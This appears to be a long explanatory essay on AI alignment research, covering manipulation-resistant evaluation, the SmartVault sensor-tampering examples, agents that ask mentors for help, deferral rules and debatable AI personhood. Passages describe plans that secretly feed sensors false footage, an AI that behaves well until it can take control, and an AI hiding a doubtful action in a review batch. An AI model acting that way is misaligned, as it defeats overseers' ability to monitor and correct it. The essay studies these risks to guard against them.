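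The AI may also be unable to repeat the marketer's reasoning, since it might know that a skilled marketer is at work without knowing which advertisements the marketer considered. Christiano and colleagues hope that the rough reasoning an AI uses to forecast the marketer's influence would also let it estimate what would have happened otherwise. They call this plausible but far from certain. Averaging can also give the wrong answer when the healthy case is unusual. For example, most possible mixtures of air would slowly derange the people who breathed them. Christiano and colleagues describe the whole approach as their best current guess.

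The averaging has two further weaknesses. If AI systems write all the advertising, and all of it encourages people to spend more, then the average version of the viewer has been manipulated too, and the method has no unmanipulated version to compare her with. The method could also throw out good influences. A student might meet the one teacher who convinces her that her society treats animals cruelly. In nearly every other history she never thinks about it, so her new opinion would look like an outlier next to the average.

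In a discussion of the proposal, Christiano partly answered the case of the teacher by suggesting that people could decide in advance what they want to influence them. A student who wants good arguments to change her mind is not indifferent between a history with the teacher and one without, so the AI shouldn't average over the two. But he accepted a difficulty that the AI safety writer Wei Dai has often raised. People's views develop largely through social life, where people also compete to influence one another, and it may be hard to separate the social influences they want from manipulation.

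### Judging a future before or after it happens

That discussion took place in 2022 with Jonathan Uesato, an AI researcher who had argued that people must judge plans in foresight, before anyone carries them out. His argument can be stated with a simple model. An AI in situation *s* considers a sequence of actions *a*, and a predictor *f* forecasts the resulting course of events, *f*(*s*, *a*). A person watches the forecast and gives it a score *H*. The AI then chooses the actions with the highest value of

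*H*(*f*(*s*, *a*)).

Since the person gives the score before anything happens, the actions can't have changed what she thinks. In the hindsight version, the AI acts first and the person scores the real result. The highest-scoring plans are then the ones that leave her pleased, which manipulation can do. People today would give the paperclip advertisement a low score in foresight, because they can see that the viewer ends up doing something they don't want, but the viewer would score it very highly in hindsight.

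Uesato's main worry was that foresight can turn into hindsight without anyone intending it. The paperclip example is unusually easy because everybody can see that an obsession with paperclips is a mistake. Realistic futures might contain new technologies, ideologies and kinds of society, and people today might be unable to tell whether the people living in them were content because life was good or because somebody had manipulated them. They might then trust the inhabitants' own opinion, which would return the judgement to people whom the plan may have manipulated.

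The choice of evidence can have the same effect. If the predictor forecasts only a future person's review of her own life, the person in the present has only that review to judge by. Forecasting camera footage is better, unless the footage mostly shows future people reading their reviews aloud. Uesato concluded that people would need much better foresight, perhaps with AI systems helping them break down the question or debating it in front of them.

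Christiano agreed with much of this. He said that narrow elicitation would not directly prevent manipulation, that trusting future people about how good their world is would bring the problem back, and that people in 2022 could not judge whether a realistic future was good. He added that ARC internally used the name "flourishing-prime" for bad futures that are very hard to tell apart from flourishing. In such a future, people might seem busy, affectionate and satisfied, and the answers to a short list of questions might all be the ones their ancestors would have hoped for.

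His main disagreement was about how difficult the required judgements are. He expected somebody in 2028 to judge 2029 and somebody in 2029 to judge 2030, rather than anyone in 2022 to score 2030. Each would be making the kind of decision people already make about the next year of their lives. Human reasoning would not have to improve as fast as AI, because people could take their time while the AI protected them. The evidence would also be as basic as people living normal lives, eating normal food and breathing normal air.

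Short steps make the first two premises much more plausible, because people rarely struggle to say whether they are still alive and well a day later. Short steps don't remove the paperclip problem, since the viewer looks normal the day after the advertisement. Christiano still needs the comparison between possible histories, or an agreement about which influences to allow, to deal with that problem. He called the process "a bit scary", though he didn't think it was really worse than the way people already guide their own lives.

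### A predictor that loses track of the diamond

So far, the reporter has been able to give a true answer whenever a question has one. A group of researchers that included Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles argued that a perfect translator might fail even on such questions. In their example, a plan secretly takes control of every sensor in the SmartVault and feeds each one the data it would have recorded if the AI had done nothing. They call this "going into the matrix". The plan keeps control of the sensors permanently, but anything else may happen afterwards, including the theft of the diamond. The question "Is the diamond in the vault?" still has a clear answer, whether or not the diamond is stolen.

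However, the predictor can now forecast the footage without computing that answer, because the real diamond no longer affects anything the sensors will record. It needs to track the fake diamond in the false data, which behaves exactly as the real one would have if left alone. An efficient predictor might therefore reuse its old diamond variable for the fake. Its model would then contain only one diamond, which never leaves the pedestal. A translator that accurately read the variable would answer yes to the question about the vault, whether or not a thief had taken the real diamond.

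The group argues that a method that has to work in the worst case cannot ignore this kind of predictor, because it would be efficient and would forecast perfectly. They don't claim that such predictors are likely. They also suggest catching it by asking whether anybody has tampered with the sensors, since the predictor can take the shortcut only if it knows that the plan captures them. Christiano and colleagues already wanted an answer to that question, because data that doesn't really come from the camera is one of the false histories they hoped to rule out.

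In the group's second example, which is harder to catch, the plan builds an AI more intelligent than the predictor. The predictor cannot predict what the new AI will do, but it can predict that the footage will look normal, just as a chess player can predict losing to Magnus Carlsen without predicting his moves. Because the footage will look normal either way, the predictor may never work out whether the new AI captures the sensors. People would then have to ask whether the plan builds an AI capable of tampering with the sensors. Each example has a question that exposes it, but people have to think of that question, and the group saw no obvious point at which they could stop adding questions.

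One reader replied that these cases don't count as failures by ARC's standard, because the predictor doesn't know where the diamond is, and an AI cannot plan a betrayal using information it doesn't have. The group answered that the part of the system that plans may be separate from the predictor and may know things the predictor doesn't. The reader then described a design in which both parts share most of their computation, so the reporter has access to what the planner knows. The group accepted that its examples wouldn't really apply to a system built that way, but noted that ARC's report doesn't require that design.

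Shared computation doesn't help much if no part of the system detects that the plan is bad. The SmartVault's search can accidentally favour plans that fall in the predictor's blind spots. Suppose a genuine defence of the diamond has a 98 percent chance of success, and the reporter correctly gives that figure. For a plan that takes over the sensors, the reporter might give 100 percent, because the diamond in the false data is never in danger. A search for the highest reported probability would pick the sensor plan. People would be safe from it only if they had also asked about tampering.

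A mathematical result cited by Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule out such predictors. It shows that an AI that performs optimally under every change to its environment must have learned the environment's true causal structure. The predictor in these examples could meet that condition. It may have learned how thieves move diamonds, and may use that knowledge whenever the footage depends on it. The result concerns what the AI has learned across all situations, and it doesn't require the AI to work out where the diamond went in a forecast where that doesn't affect the footage.

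Friedl and colleagues assume in their proofs that each question refers unambiguously to one shared variable. The group's predictor breaks this assumption because its diamond variable changes meaning partway through the forecast. This makes it hard to say whether the translator's "yes" is a lie, an honest mistake or an answer to a different question.

### Leaving hard questions for later

The last step of the argument leaves the hardest questions to people who have had more time to think. According to Christiano and colleagues, this assumes that people will be content with AI systems that mostly wait, providing the basics according to present moral views while humanity works out what it wants. It also assumes that providing the basics is compatible with gaining enough resources and influence to act on what humanity decides.

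Some borderline questions can't be postponed. Christiano and colleagues mention that people may need new concepts to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally. An AI can leave aliens on a distant planet alone for a thousand years while people think about it. But if the aliens live in rock that a city needs for its water supply, the city has to decide what to do before anyone has the concepts. The dying man who wants a brain scan is in a similar position, because for him delaying the scan has the same result as refusing it.

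Later people may not be wiser, either. Each person would choose whom to trust with the next judgement, usually their own near-future self, and small mistakes could build up. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't at all clear that this leads to a good outcome, but they think the risk is basically the same without AI, since everyone already relies on the person they will be tomorrow. That comparison holds only if the defence against manipulation works. At present, nobody can search through millions of possible remarks for the one that will change a listener's values in five years. Once an AI can, people's future selves will be less reliable judges than they are now.

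Waiting also helps only if the AI still does what people want once they have decided. Even a reward based on perfectly honest answers might not ensure that. In a separate discussion of how to use elicited knowledge, one commenter pointed out that an AI trained on a correct measure of good outcomes could still plan to behave well only until it has a chance to take control. If the reward depends only on whether the results are good, such an AI would score perfectly until it tried to take control.

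## Asking people before an exotic transformation

An AI that rejected every unclear future would never scan the dying man's brain, even though he wants it to. An AI could instead wait for people to decide whether to go ahead with any plan that would cause an exotic transformation. An exotic transformation is a change, such as copying a mind, that takes the world out of the determinate range.

A usable rule for asking first has to specify what triggers a question, whom the AI asks, what it does while they decide, and what their answer covers. In the dying man's case, the trigger is a plan that would leave it unclear whether he is alive. The AI might ask him, his doctors or a court. In the meantime it could keep him comfortable and leave his brain alone. If he agrees, the AI may do one scan and run one simulation, but it may not make a second copy or scan another patient.

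The trigger also has to come early enough. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents in simulated control tasks to detect and avoid irreversible states, and to ask for help if they entered one anyway. Asking afterward works when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table, because a person can pick it up, but nobody can put a brain back together after a destructive scan.

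### A decision instead of a missing fact

If the owner of a diamond asks a guard whether somebody swapped it last night, the guard can answer with a fact. The dying man can also report some facts, such as whether he wants the scan and whether he has understood the procedure. But nothing he knows would settle whether he will survive the scan, so on that question he contributes a decision rather than a fact.

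New evidence can show that the guard was wrong, but it is hard to see what could show that the man was wrong to count the simulation as himself, since it will thank the technicians whether or not he was right. His wife might refuse the same scan, and it's possible that neither of them is mistaken.

The choice of whom to ask therefore matters more than it does with the guard. Two honest guards with a good view of the vault will usually agree, but the man might permit the scan while the hospital's ethics committee forbids it. An AI that could choose which of them to ask could then control the outcome, so people would have to settle in advance who decides each kind of case.

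The wording of the question matters. "Shall we move you into a computer?" implies that the person survives, and "Shall we destroy your brain and run a program that talks like you?" suggests that they don't. It would be fairer to describe what will happen in terms that clearly apply, and then tell the person that nobody can say whether they would survive.

An AI might become very good at predicting these decisions. If it were certain what the guard would report, it would have little reason to ask him. But a surgeon who is certain a patient would agree to an operation still asks, because the patient's agreement is part of what makes the operation acceptable.

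The man's consent doesn't give the question a clear answer, and his insurer still has to decide whether to pay his widow. Deferral is more permissive than avoidance because it allows the world to enter states where such questions have no clear answer, if the right people agree.

While people decide, the AI needs a default that is reversible and keeps the important questions clear, which usually means carrying on as before. Silence should count as refusal, because otherwise an AI could gain consent by asking people while they slept. But carrying on as before would kill the cyclist with the brain injury, whose heart will stop for good within minutes. In emergencies like his, people would have to decide in advance, as patients already do when they leave written instructions about resuscitation.

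### An agent that respects precedent

Several mathematical results show that an agent can avoid disasters by asking for help, even as it asks less and less often. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the agent asks for help by deferring to a mentor, which then chooses the action. The mentor may be a human or a policy already known to be safe.

The agent starts with a countable set of world-models, which are hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards. It gives each one a prior probability and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. At every step it takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a number β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy π that does best in the worst of these models:

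maximise over π the minimum of *V*(π, ν) over the retained models ν,

where *V*(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward from following π if ν is true. Raising β retains more models and makes the agent more cautious.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs. It calculates *X*, the value of letting that mentor act in that world, and compares it with *Y*, the worst-case value of its own best policy. It defers if *X* is greater than *Y* plus a random positive number, or if *Y* is zero.

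Now let *E* be an event that has never happened. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c*·*w*),

the agent never causes *E* for the first time. Either the mentor takes the action that causes it, or it never happens. Here *w* is the prior probability of the true world-model. The number *c* compares that with the prior probability of a variant, which matches the true model until *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever.

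The proof relies on this variant. Until *E* happens, the variant and the true model make identical predictions, so any evidence against one counts equally against the other. If β is high enough, the agent always retains the variant, and any policy that would cause *E* at the next step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks a policy with a higher value, or defers if there isn't one. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, the designers need β above 0.9999999 to keep the chance of failure below 1 percent.

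The agent is cautious, but its expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of ½. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

The designers don't have to describe *E* in advance, which is a great advantage if *E* is a kind of transformation that nobody has thought of. But a program must be able to recognise *E* from the agent's history of actions and observations, within limits on time and memory. If it takes a very long program to recognise that a human question no longer has a clear answer, and the prior gives more weight to short programs, *c* will be tiny and β will have to be extremely close to 1.

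The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, and the results about reward and deferral assume that the mentor's policy is among them too. Those results hold only in the long run, with no bound on how long that might be. The calculations are intractable unless the set of models is very simple, so Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal that practical systems might approximate.

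### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, rely on similarity between situations in place of Bayesian beliefs. At each step *t*, their agent sees an input *x*ₜ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*) is the chance that action *y* avoids catastrophe at that step, where a catastrophe is any irreparable harm. Multiplying the payoffs over all *T* steps gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent's regret is the amount by which its chance falls short of the mentor's:

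Π μₜ(*x*ₜ, mentor's action) − Π μₜ(*x*ₜ, agent's action).

The agent never sees the payoffs, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It can learn only from the mentor. An assumption called local generalisation makes this possible. If the agent faces *x* and copies what the mentor would do at *x*′, its payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's action at *x* by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′.

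The first result is that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor shrinks towards zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1. This means that in the worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof works by adding up small risks. Suppose the inputs are a million random numbers between 0 and 1, and the interval has 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and learning which one reveals nothing about the other sections. An agent that asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it gets about 450,000 inputs wrong. If *L* is 1, each wrong action has an average chance of 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of avoiding one altogether is roughly 1 in 77,000.

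The agent can succeed if it knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's policy and that class isn't too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of actions. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that limits how many mistakes the adversary can force on the best learner.

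Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and shifts weight towards the candidates that agree with the answers. Before taking an action, it also compares the current input with the earlier inputs where this check led it to ask and the mentor took that action. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor. For inputs described by *n* numbers, the total regret shrinks roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). The total regret and the rate of asking therefore both go to zero.

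In that model, the agent tries only to avoid catastrophe. A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025), covers agents that must also earn reward, in a world where some actions permanently close off parts of the future and nobody resets the agent to the start. It illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two unlabelled actions. One leads to Heaven, with high reward forever, and the other to Hell, with low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying them has no safe way to find out which is which.

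Regret here compares how the mentor and the agent do when they start from the same place and follow separate paths. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret is *T* − 1. Under some earlier definitions, regret depends only on the states the agent reaches, so an agent in Hell counts as successful because it can do no better there.

For the same kinds of policy class, total regret and the number of questions both provably grow roughly in proportion to *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), which is slower than *T*. The proof splits the regret into a part that comes from reaching worse states than the mentor and a part that comes from acting worse than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches. Asking in unfamiliar states keeps the first part small because it limits how far the agent's path can stray from the mentor's.

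They compare this with a 2019 theorem by Kosoy, which covers a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one. However, Kosoy's agent can become optimal even if the mentor isn't, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. When there are many dimensions, the number of questions grows almost as fast as the number of steps. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the formula gives about 530,000 questions before any constant factors. The agent must also observe the state of the world completely and measure distances between states perfectly. In Plaut and colleagues' example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually mean about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different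 cases as similar.

### Why unfamiliar cases are not the same as unclear ones

For Cohen and Hutter, an event is unfamiliar if it has never happened. In both papers by Plaut and colleagues, a situation is unfamiliar if it is far from those the agent has already asked about. Neither definition depends on whether human words clearly apply to the result.

| Case | Has it never happened before? | Is it far from earlier questions? | Is it clear how to describe the result? |
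|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge with an entirely new design | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The first destructive brain scan | Yes | Yes | No |
| The thousandth such scan | No | No | No |

An agent that asks about unfamiliar cases would ask about the bridge, even though everyone will know whether it stands or falls, but it might not ask about the thousandth scan. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee covers an event only until it first happens, and an agent that relies on similarity could copy what the mentor did for an earlier patient. But whether the thousandth patient survives the scan is as unclear as it was for the first, and this patient may not want to take the chance.

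Adding each patient's wishes to the description of the situation would help, but the more basic problem is that people facing a new kind of unclear case may not have a fixed policy. In the two papers by Plaut and colleagues, the mentor's policy is fixed before the agent starts, and each question reveals part of it. People might instead decide one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday, after hearing a good objection. There would then be no fixed standard for measuring regret.

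The payoffs have a similar problem. They are probabilities of avoiding catastrophe, so they assume there is a fact about whether a catastrophe happened. If it is unclear whether the scan killed the man, that probability may not be well defined. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also want the mentor to be almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to abandon an application if no such mentor exists. In unclear cases, people may not be able to say which mentors are safe.

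People could bring the situation closer to what the theorems assume by making rules and sticking to them, as courts do with precedent. If a court rules that such scans need the patient's written consent and a second doctor, later questions have a factual answer, which is what the ruling requires. But the AI would apply a bad early ruling as faithfully as a good one.

### When a question is worth its cost

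The theorems concern how often an agent has to ask over a long period. A simple calculation shows when a single question is worthwhile. Call a transformation wrongful if it is exotic and the right people would have refused it. Suppose that asking costs 1 unit, a wrongful transformation costs 10,000, and *p* is the chance that a planned action would cause one. Acting without asking has an expected cost of 10,000*p*. If asking always prevents the harm, the AI should ask whenever

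10,000*p* > 1, or *p* > 1/10,000.

At *p* = 1/1,000, for example, acting without asking costs 10 units on average, against 1 unit for asking.

If reviewers would stop only a fraction *r* of wrongful transformations, asking them is worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the transformation is wrongful, is greater than 1/(10,000*r*). With *r* = ½, the threshold rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, so it is rational to consult careless reviewers less often.

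Dropping the plan may be better than asking about it or carrying it out. If an ordinary alternative does almost the same job with a loss of only 0.3 units, the AI should choose it over asking, which loses 1 unit. A good deferral rule would therefore have the AI look for ordinary alternatives before asking anyone.

The figure of 10,000 is only an illustration, and people would have to choose the real one. If they treated some transformations as infinitely bad, the AI would have to ask about every action that had any chance of causing one. It is also difficult to estimate such small chances and to detect when a question is about to stop having a clear answer.

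### A million questions

Suppose the AI plans a million routine actions in a day, each with a 1 in 9,000 chance of causing a wrongful transformation. Each risk is just above the threshold, so the AI asks a million questions. Answering them at 30 seconds each would take more than 8,300 hours, or over 1,000 people working an eight-hour day.

About 111 of the million actions are wrongful. Someone who reviews 960 cases a day will meet one roughly every nine working days, and will probably approve it out of habit. If reviewers miss half of the wrongful cases, the threshold for asking is a 1 in 5,000 chance that the action is wrongful, and none of the million actions meets it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, raises the same concern on a smaller scale: users who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything.

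Batching means asking about many actions together, which reduces the number of questions. It works best when the actions share a single risk. Suppose an AI plans to fit 1,000 patients with the same brain implant, and the only doubt is whether this design interferes with memory in a way that makes it unclear who the patient is. One answer settles all 1,000 cases. Because asking once protects 1,000 people instead of one, the threshold for asking falls to 1 in 10 million.

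If the risks are independent, batching makes them hard to spot. Among 1,000 unrelated actions, each with a 1 in 9,000 chance of being wrongful, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one is, and a reviewer would have to read the whole batch to find it. An AI that assembled its own batches could also hide a doubtful action among hundreds of routine ones.

A standing permission lets people decide once about a range of future actions. OpenAI calls this a scope of autonomy. The user and the assistant agree on which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. Every scope has a time limit, after which the assistant stops until the user confirms a new one. If a task requires anything outside the scope, the assistant has to ask, even if going ahead seems to be in the user's interest. In OpenAI's example, an assistant books a business trip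 to London within a $4,000 budget without asking the user about each reservation.

It may be unclear whether a person's permission covers an exotic transformation. "Do whatever keeps my father alive" permits surgery, but it may not permit a brain scan, because it is unclear whether the scan would keep him alive. The AI could read a permission as covering only clear cases and ask about the rest, so that it doesn't settle the unclear question itself.

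A whitelist avoids some of this by naming kinds of action instead of results. A hospital might list hip replacements and hearing implants, which people have lived with for decades, and require asking people before any other treatment. Even harmless new treatments would have to wait for approval, and a series of listed operations might add up to something nobody had approved. Random checks could show when a list had gone out of date. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues do something similar by sometimes asking the mentor at random, even in familiar situations.

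### What developers' published rules cover

Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, an assistant should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and prefer actions it can easily undo. If the user's intentions are unclear, it should avoid risking harm that nobody could reverse. OpenAI also prohibits certain high-risk activities, such as hacking, acquiring resources and self-modification, unless the assistant's instructions explicitly authorise them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

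The 2025 rules on scope and side effects cover uncertainty about what the user wants and effects the user might not expect. They do not mention outcomes that people would be unable to describe clearly. The dying man's instructions are clear, and the destruction of his brain is an expected part of the plan. An assistant following these rules would probably still ask him to confirm, because the scan is irreversible. It would have less reason to ask about a reversible procedure, such as freezing a healthy woman for a century and then reviving her, even though people might not know whether to call her alive while she was frozen.

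One precaution OpenAI recommends, having the assistant back up the current state before an irreversible step, could itself cause the problem. Backing up a folder of documents is sensible, but backing up a person's mind would mean copying it, which is already an exotic transformation.

OpenAI replaced the 2025 version of its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version, which is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The aim is for models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while remaining under human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious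 for several reasons, and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the broad aim that Claude models should be very helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". This gives a model a reason to stop or ask before most drastic actions. It doesn't settle what to do when the outcome is indeterminate, because whether the brain scan is unsafe for the dying man depends on whether he survives it.

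## Not creating beings whose moral status is unclear

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and Mara Garza proposed a rule against creating AI systems of unclear moral status in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They now call it the design policy of the excluded middle. Their *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) advises developers not to build an AI when people can't tell whether it would have as strong a moral claim on them as a human being has. Under this policy, developers may build systems that clearly lack such a claim and use them as tools. They may also build systems that clearly have one, if that ever becomes possible, but must then treat them as equals.

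The policy is meant for the people who design AI, but an AI that helps to design its successors could follow it too.

### The dilemma about rights

Schwitzgebel and Garza start from the premise that two beings can deserve different degrees of moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way. They add that some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any relevant way, so those AIs would deserve the same consideration as humans. The argument doesn't specify which differences are relevant, so it works equally well for people who care most about suffering and those who care most about rational choice.

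Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, adds a premise about consciousness, which means having experiences such as feeling pain or hearing a tune. On this premise, an AI with no experiences would fall far short of being a person, while one with the full range of human experiences would be a person whatever its body was like. By "person" he means a being with the same full moral standing as an ordinary human.

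Schwitzgebel also expects engineers to build very sophisticated systems before anyone can say which of them are conscious. Theories of consciousness range from panpsychism, on which even fundamental particles are conscious, to views that cast doubt on whether dogs are. Suppose a robot called Alpha says that it has a rich emotional life and plans for the future. Some respectable theories might imply that Alpha is as conscious as the person it is talking to, and others that it is no more conscious than a toaster. Schwitzgebel calls such a system a debatable person. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that companies will have made thousands or millions of disputable systems before anyone knows the answer.

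People would then have to decide whether to give Alpha full rights. Suppose Alpha has a 15 percent chance of being a person and costs $10 a month to run. Deleting it to pay for a streaming subscription might be morally similar to exposing a human to a 15 percent risk of death for the same subscription. If companies made and deleted billions of such systems, and the systems were persons, this could be the worst thing any society has ever done.

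Granting full rights is also dangerous. Suppose a fire traps six robots in one room and five people in another, and rescuers can reach only one room. If the robots count as equals, the rescuers should save the robots. If the robots turn out to be unconscious machines, five people have died for nothing. Full rights would also hinder safety measures, because switching off a dangerous system would count as killing it and testing it in a simulated world would count as deceiving it.

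An obvious compromise is to weight each system's interests by the probability that it is a person. With a probability of 15 percent, rescuers would save *n* robots instead of *m* humans whenever

0.15*n* > *m*.

If each robot counted as 15 percent of a human, six robots would count for 0.9 of a human and the five people would live, but a hundred robots would count for 15 and the five people would die. Schwitzgebel rejects this compromise because nobody thinks that Alpha is worth 15 percent of a human. Alpha is probably worth far less than a human, but possibly just as much. If it is a person, the compromise makes it a second-class citizen.

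That reply is not decisive on its own, because doctors and rescuers act on probabilities and don't always act wrongly when the outcome is bad. But the risks here are correlated. Among a million unrelated patients who each have a 15 percent chance of dying, about 150,000 will die, whereas a million copies of Alpha are probably either all persons or all machines. Giving their interests partial weight would then mean either oppressing a million persons or making sacrifices for a million machines, and the errors would not average out.

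In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel considers other compromises for Alpha, an AI system whose personhood is debatable. Weighted rights would be hard to enforce. If a thief took $100 from Alpha and paid only 15 percent of a $100 penalty, the thief would keep $85. Schwitzgebel thinks "patchy" rights may work better, with full rights in some areas and none in others. For example, Alpha might have protection against assault but no vote. He would still prefer that people not create such systems "unless it's truly necessary".

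Not creating Alpha avoids both kinds of error, but only if people can do without it. Schwitzgebel and Garza think people usually can, because nothing too horrible is likely to happen if nobody builds AI with human-like moral status. They offer the policy as a guideline that other considerations can override. For instance, refusing to build a debatable person would no longer be the cautious choice if nothing else could stop a deadly epidemic.

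### An unknown fact or no fact at all

The question of whether Alpha is conscious may have an answer that nobody knows, as with the swapped diamond, or it may have no answer, as with the diamond replaced atom by atom.

Schwitzgebel's definition of a debatable person concerns ignorance. There must be substantial doubt about whether a being is a person, and the doubt must not come only from its being a borderline case. Another community, or people in the future, might know whether Alpha is a person, in which case the question has a determinate answer in the sense defined earlier. An AI required only to keep human questions determinate could then build millions of Alphas. The excluded-middle policy would forbid this, because it also covers questions that have answers we can't find out.

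If there is an unknown fact about Alpha, the whole dilemma remains. It makes sense to assign a 15 percent probability, either decision could turn out to be a terrible mistake, and waiting is useful because research might reveal the answer.

Some of Schwitzgebel's recent work makes it more plausible that there is sometimes no fact about whether a system is conscious of something. *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness* (2026) discusses Global Workspace Theory, on which information becomes conscious when a system broadcasts it to many of its processes at once. In the human brain, the broadcast may be all or nothing. But an AI could be designed so that information reached only half of the processes that might use it. It might then be neither true nor false that the AI was conscious of that information.

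The number of conscious beings may also be unclear. *When Counting Conscious Subjects* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) argues that a system could contain an indeterminate number of them, even though nobody can imagine what that would be like. Schwitzgebel also describes a being that is one individual on Monday, splits into a thousand copies on Tuesday and merges again on Wednesday. If an election falls on Tuesday, it is hard to say how many votes the being should have.

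If there is no fact about whether Alpha is a person, much of the dilemma disappears. The 15 percent figure becomes meaningless because there is no fact for it to be the probability of. Deleting Alpha would not be unknowingly killing a person, and rescuing it would not be making a sacrifice for a mere object. Intermediate treatment also becomes more attractive. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) distinguishes between giving a being the usual protections with less weight and giving it only some of them, such as protecting its basic welfare without requiring its consent. Either arrangement could be a grave injustice if Alpha might be a full person, but one of them might be what Alpha deserves if it really is an intermediate case.

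Research alone couldn't settle how to treat Alpha. People would still have to decide, and waiting would give them time to agree on a rule. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* raises the possibility that moral facts depend partly on people's best judgements, much as an object may be brown because it looks brown to ordinary people in normal light. Two societies could then give the splitting being different rights, and neither would be mistaken. But humans would be making the rule about beings they own, and a company with a million Alphas would have an obvious interest in the outcome.

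Nobody knows whether consciousness has borderline cases, so people can't escape the dilemma by assuming that Alpha is one. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that there is no fact about whether Alpha is a person, and a 15 percent chance that it is a person if there is a fact. The chance that Alpha is definitely a person is then 7.5 percent, which is still far too high a risk to take for a subscription.

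Even full knowledge of Alpha's experiences might not settle its moral status. Humans seem to exceed other animals in depth of feeling, in reasoning, and in achievements such as art and friendship, so people have never had to decide which of these matters most. An AI might reason as well as a human and feel almost nothing. The concept of a person would then splinter, in Armstrong's sense. Schwitzgebel and Garza assume there are moral facts, so they would say people didn't yet know whether such an AI deserved equal treatment. Someone who rejects that assumption might say there was no fact about whether it did.

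### Whether it is already too late

Developers may already have broken this rule. As Schwitzgebel notes, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems were already conscious. Integrated Information Theory, a well-known rival to Global Workspace Theory, implies that some current systems are at least slightly conscious. But most experts think that existing language models are not conscious, and a slightly conscious system might have much lower moral status than a person. According to *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2023), the rule can be more or less strict, and violations are especially troubling when well-informed experts disagree about whether a system's moral status is far below that of humans or close to it. Current systems probably violate only a strict version of the rule.

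*Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) argues that economic forces will produce systems of uncertain consciousness anyway, so the question is how to treat them. But avoiding them can partly succeed. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* compares avoidance to vaccination, which is worthwhile even when it doesn't eliminate a disease. If a thousand debatable persons exist, there is still good reason not to make a billion more. Schwitzgebel's wording varies. His announcement of a book on AI rights, *New book in draft! Humanlike*, rejects creating seriously debatable systems at all, whereas *Humanlike* (2026) proposes only to "minimize" it.

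A reader of the announcement asked whether people should delete the systems they already have until they have worked out those systems' moral status. The policy doesn't support that, because it only covers creating systems, and deleting one that may be a person raises the same dilemma.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the problem that developers who are permitted to build clear persons would probably have to build unclear cases first. Schwitzgebel suggests that the first conscious AI could have complex experiences, because developers may add consciousness to systems that already talk and plan well. But that would skip only the stage of simple consciousness, and people would still dispute whether the new system was conscious at all. McClelland's *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) argues that the available evidence justifies only agnosticism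 about whether an AI could be conscious. If so, nobody can currently show that an AI is clearly a person.

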